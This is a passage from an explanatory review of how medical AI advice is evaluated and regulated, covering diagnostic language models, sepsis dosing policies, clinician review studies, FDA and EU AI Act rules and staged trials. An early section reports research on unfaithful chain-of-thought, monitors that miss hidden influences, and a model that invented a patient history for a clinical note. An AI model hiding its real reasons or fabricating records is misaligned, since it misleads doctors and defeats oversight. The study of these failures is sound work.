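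Training on varied patients, as in ResidencyRL, might make a model less sensitive to wording. The published results cannot confirm this, because a terse or evasive simulated patient also reveals fewer facts, which could itself change the diagnosis. A direct test would give the trained model the same facts in several styles.

### Whether the stated reasons decided the answer

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at length. During ResidencyRL's training, the model wrote steadily more reasoning per turn. It also submitted a ranked list of possible diseases with reasons for each. A doctor could find these reasons medically sound even if they had not determined the ranking.

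Researchers test for this by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning reveals the effect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tests 12 models this way. In some tests, the researchers add something that could sway the answer, such as a hint or stored information about the user. A second model, called a monitor, then reads the reasoning without the final answer and tries to detect the influence.

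A medical version of these tests could use a man with chest pain who adds, "My cousin thinks it's heartburn." Suppose the remark changes the model's advice from emergency care to an antacid in 20 of 200 such cases. If the model's reasoning mentions the cousin's opinion as a factor in 8 of those 20, it explains the change faithfully in at most 40% of them. In the other 12 cases, a doctor might read a careful explanation about acid reflux and not learn that the cousin's opinion had changed the advice. The tests on the 12 models were not specific to medicine, so their results do not provide an error rate for diagnosis.

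Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting what the model is doing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that this happens when the reward does not capture what its designers wanted. Rewards for diagnosis are necessarily approximate because they rely on another model's grades or on the tests in an old record. The paper also lists other threats, including reasoning that takes place inside the network without being written down, which a monitor cannot read even if the written reasoning is accurate.

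Users may not see a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked vendors' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI showed customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original, and some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary can introduce errors by misreporting reasoning that was faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for people to rely on written reasoning. One is that the monitor catches the harm, so even faithful reasoning offers no protection if nobody notices the mistake in it.

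Some false statements are much easier to catch. In one ResidencyRL comparison, a patient had signs of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. The original model asked one question, advised emergency care, and then made up a medical history for the clinical note. Software could find this error by comparing the note with the conversation, without any information about how the network works.

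### Opaque words and opaque numbers

A neural network that selects vasopressor doses outputs no explanation, but its fixed list of inputs makes it comparatively easy to experiment on, as Ren and Liao did with lactate. If the network learned Q-values, a developer can also see the score of every dose it did not select, although the scores may be wrong.

A diagnostic language model gives many reasons for its diagnoses, and the transcript reliably records its questions and the answers it received. A doctor who finds no question about the name of Wendi's pill knows that the model lacked that information. She can also ask the model why it rejected another diagnosis, which she can't do with a dosing network. But the same model generates the reply, which may be no more faithful to its actual reasoning than the first explanation.

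Researchers can still change one fact and repeat the consultation. If Wendi took amlodipine instead, a different kind of blood pressure drug, the diagnosis of lisinopril-induced swelling should disappear. If it stayed, the model's explanation that it had relied on the drug's name would be false. This test covers only the facts researchers think to change, and they must repeat it many times because the model's questions vary between runs.

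Certified bounds for numbers are also hard to apply to words, because sentences have no scale for setting the largest permitted change. Adding "no" to "I have chest pain" reverses its meaning, while correcting the spelling in a message can change every line without changing what it means.

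## Hazard tests and clinician review of sepsis advice

A hospital can check a model's advice even if nobody can verify how the model arrived at it. Researchers have tested two such safeguards for sepsis. Hazard analysis defines doses that would be dangerous in particular circumstances and counts how often a policy recommends them. Clinician review relies on the bedside doctor to recognise and reject bad recommendations.

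### Four dangerous dosing scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied hazard analysis to the AI Clinician. They used AMLAS, a safety-engineering method in which a team identifies hazards, turns them into requirements, tests the model against those requirements and revises it. Doctors do not agree on the best doses for sepsis, so clinical experts defined four situations in which a dose was very likely too low or too high. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how much fluid the circulation holds.

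| Patient's condition | Dangerous choice | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
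| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose (over 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The MIMIC-III records contained 984,269 decision points. Clinicians made a dangerous choice at 21,489 of them (2.2%). The original policy would have made one at 20,079, and a version retrained to avoid these choices would have made one at 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

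The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may have been counted in two scenarios, or one of the figures may contain a mistyped digit. With the higher total, the reduction would be about 16%.

Some of the clinicians' dangerous choices were probably sound. Patients whose very low blood pressure went untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate than those who got treatment, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need an unusually high blood pressure, which would justify a large vasopressor dose. Other dangerous choices were probably made for dying patients, whom Festor and colleagues had tried to exclude. They did not compare the outcomes of safe and dangerous choices, so the lower count does not show that the policy would have harmed fewer patients.

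The test can also miss bad advice. None of the four scenarios covers the AI Clinician's advice for the woman recovering from bypass surgery. The recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours is 212 ml an hour, below the limit of 240 ml, and the vasopressor dose was about a fifth of the maximum. Festor and colleagues list further hazards that a finished system would need to account for, such as rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure.

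### Penalising a dose and forbidding it

The original policy's reward depended only on survival. To retrain it, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a clinician in the training data had made one of the four dangerous choices. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy's behaviour.

If survival earns +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty for a dangerous choice cancels out a 15-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival, ignoring discounting. The policy will still make that choice if it estimates a gain of more than 15 points.

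Suppose a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low, and the policy has learned a Q-value of 70 for no treatment and 35 for a low dose of vasopressor. The penalty lowers the first value to 40, so the policy still recommends no treatment. Forbidding the choice removes it from the comparison:

π(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a) among the actions allowed in state s

The policy now recommends the low dose regardless of the Q-value of no treatment. This matters most for rare treatments, whose estimated benefit can easily be 15 percentage points too high. A penalty is therefore weakest where the Q-values are least reliable.

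Grouping patients can weaken the penalty further. If the retrained policy kept the AI Clinician's 750 patient groups, one group might include some patients with a pressure of 52 and others with 58. If only a fifth of the untreated patients in that group had a pressure below 55, the average penalty for no treatment would be 6 points. A ban that checks each patient's pressure avoids this problem.

One advantage of penalties is that Q-learning carries them back to earlier decisions, so a policy can learn to avoid treatments that tend to lead to a dangerous situation later. A ban added after training blocks only the final unsafe action. It also leaves the choice among the remaining doses to the same Q-values, and it fails if the blood pressure reading is wrong.

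Developers could use both methods. When a system only gives advice, doctors can still prescribe a dose it is forbidden to recommend, so the usual objection to a ban, that a forbidden dose is occasionally right, matters little.

### An estimated value of 99.5

Festor and colleagues concluded that the penalties made the policy safer without harming its performance. They based the claim about performance on off-policy evaluation, which gave median values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained policy and 0 for the clinicians.

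If rewards run from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 means a 99.75% chance of survival, so only one patient in 400 would die. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) put the 90-day mortality of such patients at around 20%, or 80 in 400. No one has good reason to believe that changing the doses of two drugs could prevent 79 of those 80 deaths.

Discounting makes the figure even less credible. If the team kept the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, the estimate would exceed the highest possible reward for almost every patient.

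The clinicians' value of 0, by contrast, is too low. It implies that half of their patients died, whereas a mortality of 20% gives a value of 60 before discounting. The penalties do not explain the gap, because the team left them out of the clinicians' value. Discounting would move 60 towards zero, but it would also lower the policy's value. Because the evaluation does not reproduce the results of the care patients received, it is a poor guide to how they would have fared under different care.

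The team resampled the data 2,000 times, and at least half of the estimates for the original policy were 99.5. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are reliable, because it would also occur if nearly all the weight fell on a group of survivors, as it did for some naive rules in other sepsis studies. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* reports a value of 83.8 for a version of the AI Clinician retrained on MIMIC-IV, and gives the original's range as 80 to 90.

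The fall from 99.5 to 90 is therefore weak evidence about whether the penalties led to any deaths. Festor and colleagues point out that some fall was inevitable, because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not. The counts of dangerous choices are more useful, since anyone can check them against the records without estimating what would have happened to the patients.

### Doctors on a simulated ward

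When a policy still recommends thousands of dangerous doses, someone needs to stop them. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would do so in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin they could examine, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher.

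The physicians first chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. They then saw a recommendation on a screen and could change their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, without an AI system. Each physician saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

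Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where physicians let the advice stand and asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have rejected the advice, though the study did not test this. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior physicians 28%, so the safeguard partly depends on a colleague being available.

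On a ward where dangerous advice was rare, most of the recommendations doctors stopped would be safe. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were dangerous, close to the original AI Clinician's rate in the hazard analysis. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would stop about 17 of the 20 and let three through. They would also stop 284 of the 980 safe recommendations, so only about one stop in 18 would prevent a dangerous dose. Doctors who keep overruling safe advice may come to ignore the system altogether, and those who find its advice nearly always acceptable may check it less carefully.

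The task was easier than it would be in practice because the physicians had no time pressure, made only one decision per patient, and committed to a dose before they saw the advice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have raised the stopping rate. A moderate overdose repeated every hour would be harder to notice.

For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, decided to stop the unsafe treatment but then allowed it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward, but they show that a colleague's confidence in the software can weaken a physician's review of its advice.

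### The effect of explanations

One reason to explain a recommendation is to help doctors recognise when it is wrong. So far, the evidence from sepsis gives little support for the idea that explanations do this.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with an explanation ranking the measurements behind it. Compared with doses chosen without help, the suggestion alone changed fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation changed them by 85. The average change in vasopressor dose was 0.05 µg/kg/min in both cases. The advice influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no measurable further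 effect. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice.

Some doctors objected that the highlighted measurements made no physiological sense. This is a problem for designers because an algorithm is most valuable when it finds patterns that doctors have missed, but doctors are likely to find an accurate explanation of such a pattern implausible.

The simulated ward offered four explanations at once:

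- a description of how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than the alternatives'
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important measurements
- the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the 38 physicians looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, and nearly all the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. Festor and colleagues found that the physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

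These results do not prove that explanations are useless, because every physician in the simulation saw all four and there was no comparison group without them. Some physicians may also have spotted the extreme dose at once and needed no explanation. The researchers had invented the advice, so the explanations could not reveal a real policy's bad reasons. A doctor might learn more from a faithful statement that only six similar patients had ever received the dose.

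### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Doctors can also do more than block advice or let it through. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* reports interviews with 24 intensive-care clinicians, who thought aloud while choosing treatment for four patients from MIMIC-IV. Three of the cases came with advice from the retrained AI Clinician. The researchers chose cases in which its advice differed from common practice.

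Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three followed or rejected it as a whole, depending on how sure they were. The other 12 adapted it, for example by accepting the fluid but refusing the vasopressor, changing the dose, or waiting to see whether one treatment worked before starting the other.

Clinicians made the same overall choice as the AI in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. They rated the system as more useful when it explained its advice, but they did not agree with it more often. Some lost confidence when the advice went against guidelines. One clinician said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI," when it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was not low.

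Clinicians can improve on bad advice through negotiation. In the newest experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 American critical-care physicians each received up to six difficult cases. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, without seeing the AI's advice. The AI, which did not use reinforcement learning, recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among similar past patients.

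| Condition | Decisions the panel rated as optimal (%) | If physicians had always followed the advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1 | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3 | 31.8 |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9 | 31.2 |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9 | 43.2 |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than treatments that differed more from the advice. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

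It is less clear that they did better than physicians working alone, because the difference between 56.3% and 47.1% could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Physicians also chose the system's exact recommendation 26.8% of the time when they saw it, compared with 8.0% without advice. Poor advice influenced them about as strongly as good advice.

### When good advice looks wrong

A policy can improve on usual care only by sometimes recommending something that doctors would not have done. But such a recommendation is also the main sign that the policy has gone wrong. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

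Suppose a policy gives 100 surprising recommendations, of which 70 are better than the doctor's own plan and 30 are worse. If the doctor rejects them all, 70 patients miss out on better treatment, and if the doctor accepts them all, the other 30 are harmed. All 100 look equally odd, so to do better than either, the doctor needs more evidence to tell the good recommendations from the bad.

Researchers have yet to test properly whether physicians can recognise advice that is both surprising and right. The simulation included no such advice, because its safe advice was meant to look reasonable to most specialists and its unsafe advice was not. The clinicians who thought aloud did receive surprising advice, but nobody knew whether it was correct. In the 2026 experiment, a treatment better than anything the panel favoured would have counted as a mistake.

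One safeguard is to favour advice that resembles what doctors already do. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* is the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test", which measures how well clinicians can tell AI-generated treatment plans from human ones and whether they consider the plans safe. A system whose plans are indistinguishable from a competent doctor's is unlikely to recommend anything absurd. It could still help an inexperienced or overworked team, but it would add little to the care a good team already provides.

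Doctors can sometimes get the missing evidence at the bedside. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* said they would gather more information before deciding, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. Doctors can use such a check to tell whether a patient needs fluid now, but they cannot observe in one patient whether starting a vasopressor two hours earlier improves survival at 90 days. To judge surprising advice of that kind, they need a trial showing that following the system's advice helps patients on average. Several clinicians in the study wanted such a trial before they would trust the system.

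### Whether review is enough

The first argument for relying on clinician review is that doctors know things the software does not. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid that a patient loses in ways no instrument records. The software may misjudge the patient's fluid balance and recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor can also reconsider within the hour if the patient's blood pressure does not respond. The fair comparison is with current care, which is far from perfect. Unaided physicians in the 2026 experiment chose an optimal treatment less than half the time. On this view, software that makes doctors think again may be worthwhile even if its advice is mediocre.

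The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and to disregard, or not look for, evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

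Those results are much worse than the 83% stopping rate in the sepsis simulation. A likely reason is that the wrong mammogram categories were plausible, while the unsafe doses were extreme. If so, review would work best against errors that a hazard rule could also catch, and worst against ordinary-looking doses that are wrong for the patient. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and no sepsis study has measured how often doctors accept moderately harmful doses under real working conditions.

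Clinician review is therefore a reasonable safeguard against gross errors, as long as doctors have the time and authority to overrule the software, but it is not adequate on its own. Even in favourable conditions, physicians neither stopped nor escalated about 8% of extreme doses. A simple ban would have blocked many such doses without depending on anyone's attention. Asking doctors to record their own plan before they see the advice might reduce automation bias, but it takes up time that the system was supposed to save.

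### Who answers for a harmful dose

Habli and colleagues argue that keeping a doctor in charge of the final decision does not settle who is accountable for it. They discuss moral accountability rather than legal liability, and use two traditional conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had control over the action and must have understood it well enough to foresee its likely consequences.

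A doctor who follows the AI Clinician controls whether the patient gets the dose, but not how the software interpreted the patient's data, and she cannot find out exactly why it recommended that dose. She can work out the treatment herself, in which case the software adds little, or accept advice she does not fully understand. Habli and colleagues regard both options as undesirable. The negotiation seen in later studies partly avoids this dilemma, because a doctor can use the advice as one piece of evidence without repeating all the work or simply obeying.

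Accountability also affects which advice doctors will follow. A doctor who accepts an unusual recommendation will have to explain why she departed from normal practice if the patient dies. If she rejects a recommendation that would have saved the patient, her treatment will look normal and probably nobody will question it. Placing all the responsibility on her therefore gives her a reason to reject surprising advice that might improve care.

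Habli and colleagues want developers and safety engineers to share the responsibility, although they concede that neither group fully meets the two conditions. Sharing it is fair because developers make choices that no bedside doctor can inspect. The developers of the retrained policy chose the 30-point penalty and knew that it left 18,929 dangerous recommendations. No one could reasonably blame a doctor for accepting a recommended dose unless she knew which situations led to those recommendations and how many past patients had received that dose.

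Developers normally set out such evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli and colleagues argue that the safety case has to change after installation because the software alters how doctors work. If a hospital's doctors stop 29% of safe advice in the first month and 5% a year later, they may have learned to recognise good advice, or they may have stopped checking. The hospital could find out which by reviewing how often they still stop dangerous doses.

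## Regulatory requirements and staged clinical testing

Hospitals can check software already in use by reviewing how often their doctors stop dangerous doses. Developers must also meet legal conditions before they sell the software, and these differ between the United States and the European Union.

Two hypothetical products show how the rules work. The first is a sepsis adviser that reads a patient's vital signs and laboratory results every hour and recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor to an intensive-care doctor. The second is an insulin controller for people with type 1 diabetes. It reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and sets the pump's dose without human approval. Both products use a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

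### When advice counts as a device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, interprets the four criteria that such software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
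- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not direct the professional's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The sepsis adviser fails the fourth criterion because it supports a critical, time-sensitive decision. FDA does not accept that such software can meet this criterion, since a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The adviser probably fails the first criterion too, because the guidance treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen measurements as a pattern, though it generally does not treat vital signs taken at separate visits as one.

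Software can recommend similar treatments without being regulated as a device. One example in the guidance reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. Its task is less urgent than the sepsis adviser's, and it offers a choice. FDA also says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy would hardly help the sepsis adviser, because several doses are often defensible in sepsis. National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many other health-care settings, so developers of less urgent tools face some uncertainty.

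The insulin controller is a device because it analyses a continuous stream of sensor readings and no professional reviews its doses. The guidance even classes a calculator that suggests mealtime insulin doses to patients as a device.

For software that leaves enough time for review, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm, its data and its validation, and says the software should flag missing or unexpected inputs to the doctor. The guidance sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful, so a ranking of measurements that sounds right to doctors could look adequate even if the network had used something else.

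Advice is not necessarily robust just because a doctor can review its basis. AT50, the two-threshold rule for pausing a prostate cancer drug, might meet all four criteria if software presented it as one option among several. A doctor can read the rule in seconds and has a month to think about it. Yet simulated errors in the PSA test removed nearly all of the rule's advantage. Software that meets the criteria avoids FDA's device review, so the agency would not ask its developer to test for such errors.

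### Approving changes in advance

A developer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to FDA again. Since 2022, federal law has also let FDA approve specified future changes along with the original device, under a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance on these plans for AI, first finalised in December 2024, FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A developer that keeps to the plan can make those changes without a new application.

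The sepsis adviser's plan might allow yearly retraining as long as the policy's estimated value does not fall. That would be a poor safeguard, because the policies that Lu and colleagues trained with different random seeds had similar estimated values but recommended different treatment. A better protocol would run the old and new versions on the same patients, count how many doses differ by a clinically important amount, and return the new version to testing if the count exceeds a set limit. The developer has to propose the limit, and FDA has to judge whether it is strict enough.

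Two FDA guidance documents are relevant to the insulin controller, one from 2012 on artificial pancreas systems and one from 2023 on devices with physiologic closed-loop control. The 2023 guidance treats the sensor, the controller and the part that delivers treatment as one system, and covers what the device should do when the loop fails. The whole system is the right thing to test because the controller can calculate correctly and still cause an overdose if the sensor reads too high. Developers still have to justify the size and duration of the sensor errors they test.

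### The AI Act and medical-device law

European medical device law already covers both closed-loop treatment systems and software that informs treatment decisions. It puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class, along with decision software if a wrong decision could cause death. An outside body must assess products in this class.

That assessment also brings them under the EU's AI Act. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the political deal of May 2026 left medical devices in the high-risk group, although industry had hoped for an exemption.

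The deal postponed the requirements. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. In December 2026, neither invented product therefore has to meet the Act's requirements on transparency, human oversight and robustness.

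Some products may never have to meet these requirements. If the developer puts the sepsis adviser on the market before August 2028, the requirements will apply only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant change if the software looks the same but recommends different doses.

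Developers may also face fewer requirements. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where device law and other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that developers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal under which the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

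The table applies the three main articles to the invented products.

| AI Act article | Sepsis adviser | Insulin controller | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Doctors must be able to interpret the recommended dose | Instructions must describe foreseeable risks, such as sensor faults | How faithful an explanation has to be |
| 14, human oversight | Doctors must be able to override the advice and know about automation bias | Someone must be able to halt the system in a safe state | How many dangerous doses people have to catch |
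| 15, robustness | The system must cope with errors such as late or missing results | The system must cope with sensor faults and tampering | Which errors, how large, and how far the dose may change |

A stop button is harder to design for a system that controls an insulin pump than for one that advises doctors. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires a way to stop the system "in a safe state". Doctors go on treating the patient if an advisory system stops, but a person with type 1 diabetes soon has no insulin if the pump stops. If the pump instead returns to a preset rate, it may add insulin when glucose is already low. The safe state therefore depends on the patient's true glucose level, which a faulty sensor cannot supply, and the person responsible for pressing the button may be asleep.

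The wording on robustness is looser still. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It mentions adversarial examples and calls for consistent performance throughout a system's life, which arguably covers distribution shift. It does not mention design choices, so a developer could train five policies that recommend different doses, sell one, and never report how much its doses differed from the others'. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in these provisions and hope that technical standards will help fix them.

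Developers also have to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, which is difficult because nobody knows the correct dose for most patients with sepsis. They could report how often the policy agrees with doctors, but a policy that always agreed would add nothing. They could instead report the policy's estimated value, but this can be implausibly high, as it was for the AI Clinician.

### Zhao's evidence ladder

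The laws give little guidance on the order in which developers should gather evidence for a treatment policy. In September 2026, Zhao proposed a six-rung "evidence ladder" that sets out such an order. The last column of the table applies it to the sepsis adviser.

| Rung | Question | Evidence for the sepsis adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Doctors justify the hourly step, the choice of doses and the reward |
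| 2. Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Counts of similar patients on each dose, and checks for hidden severity and timing errors |
| 3. Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, their effective sample sizes, and a comparison with simple rules |
| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Results with other rewards, random seeds, patient groups and hospitals |
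| 5. Prospective study | Does the policy help on a working ward? | Silent running, supervised use and a controlled trial |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, repeated audits and a plan for withdrawal |

Each stage depends on the earlier ones. A high estimated value in the third stage is unreliable if the records contain almost no patients who received the recommended dose, a problem that should be caught in the second stage. Many sepsis studies went straight to estimation and only listed confounding as a limitation. Few policies have reached the fifth stage, and only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed included a prospective trial.

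Zhao also wants each study to publish an evidence card. It would list the highest rung the policy has reached, the share of its decisions that lack reliable support in the data, and the policies its developers rejected. Including the rejected policies would fill the gap in Article 15, because buyers would learn about the other four policies.

Zhao also proposes that uncertainty should change what the software does. A policy that sometimes gives no advice may be more useful than one that always gives a recommendation. For example, if only six similar patients have received a dose, the software could decline to recommend it, request another measurement or refer the case to a senior doctor.

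The testing ladder comes from a narrative review, and nobody has tested whether policies that go through its stages turn out better. It also doesn't set thresholds for passing each stage. Rhee's six checks provide a few for the middle stages, but those thresholds are also untested.

### From silent running to withdrawal

In a silent trial, the software runs on live patient data while its advice stays hidden from the people giving treatment. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) reports a precursor to this kind of trial that used old records. Three consultants gave doses, with a margin of uncertainty, for ten patients from MIMIC-III. The new policy's vasopressor doses fell outside all three consultants' margins 3% of the time, compared with 23% for the AI Clinician's model. The published percentages are consistent with a total of about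 30 decisions, so these figures probably represent one decision and seven decisions respectively.

Live data have problems that don't show up in old records, such as late laboratory results and disconnected monitors. For the sepsis adviser, the hospital would count missing inputs, doses that break a hazard rule, and sudden changes of advice. If none of 3,000 independent recommendations were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as one in 1,000. Hourly recommendations for the same patient are far from independent, so the hospital would need many more to establish the same limit.

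Silent running is less informative for the insulin controller because its doses never reach the patient, and the next glucose reading reflects the doses actually given. A controller that would give slightly too much insulin six times in a row might look only slightly wrong each time. Its developer has to test the full loop in a simulator first, then in volunteers under close supervision, with a separate glucose meter to catch sensor errors.

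In the next stage, supervised use, doctors would write down their own sepsis plan before seeing the adviser's dose, then record what they gave and why. Software should block clearly dangerous doses before anyone sees them, since physicians in the simulated ward did not stop them all. The hospital could begin with daytime shifts, when senior staff are available, and review every override. This stage shows whether the advice is usable and how it changes treatment, but without a comparison group it can't show whether patients live longer.

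Showing that the sepsis adviser reduces deaths takes a randomised trial. The trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. Doctors who use the adviser on some patients may start treating others the same way. Having whole hospitals switch between using it and not using it would reduce this problem, but usually requires more patients. A third group treated by a simple written rule would show whether the hospital needs the algorithm at all. The developer should freeze the policy during the trial so that the result applies to a known version.

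An insulin trial can be smaller if it measures time in range, which changes within days, but a small trial may miss severe hypoglycaemia because it is rare. If none of 300 patients had an episode, the true risk could still be about 1%.

After the trial, someone has to monitor the system for declining performance. Zhao recommends tracking the doses it suggests, outcomes in different patient groups, overrides and data quality. Tracking mortality alone would reveal a problem very late. To reliably detect a rise from 20% to 22%, a hospital treating 500 patients a year would have to compare about 6,500 patients before the change with 6,500 after it, which means 13 years of data on each side. A sudden increase in high vasopressor doses could show up within a week.

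Withdrawal works only if the hospital has planned for it and set the triggers in advance, for example one blocked dose that should have been impossible, or a doubling of missing inputs. A named doctor on each shift should have the authority to switch the adviser off without asking the developer. The hospital also needs to keep the previous version and know whether it still works with the current data feeds. For the insulin controller, the manufacturer must be able to alert every user and move them to a safe dosing method, which may mean returning to injections temporarily.

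### Oversight loosened by patient count

A lower-risk treatment might allow a much faster sequence. Suppose a US state lets software issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued. From then on, the physician checks a weekly sample.

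The short list is a good safeguard because it works however the software chooses. The patient counts are harder to defend as evidence of safety. If the first 100 patients include no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one it could be 0.6%. A schedule with those limits may be tolerable for acne creams but would be reckless for vasopressors. The final stage is also poor at catching rare mistakes. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, the physician would find no errors in most weeks. A better schedule would loosen oversight only when the error rate is low enough, and tighten it again if the rate rises.

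State approval would also not settle the federal regulatory question, because software that gives treatment recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device under FDA's guidance.

### Too slow or too weak

Many in industry think regulators already ask for too much. Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* reports complaints that FDA's 2022 guidance was far narrower than Congress intended and risked inhibiting innovation. The law firm regards the 2026 version as a clarification rather than a wholesale reversal. In Europe, the trade association MedTech Europe (2026) argued that even an August 2028 deadline was unrealistic, partly because many member states had yet to appoint the authorities the system depends on.

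Delay can cause deaths. If the sepsis adviser really lowered mortality from 20% to 18%, withholding it from 1,000 patients would mean 20 more deaths. A trial with 12,000 patients takes years, and by its end the developer may have a better model that nobody has tested.

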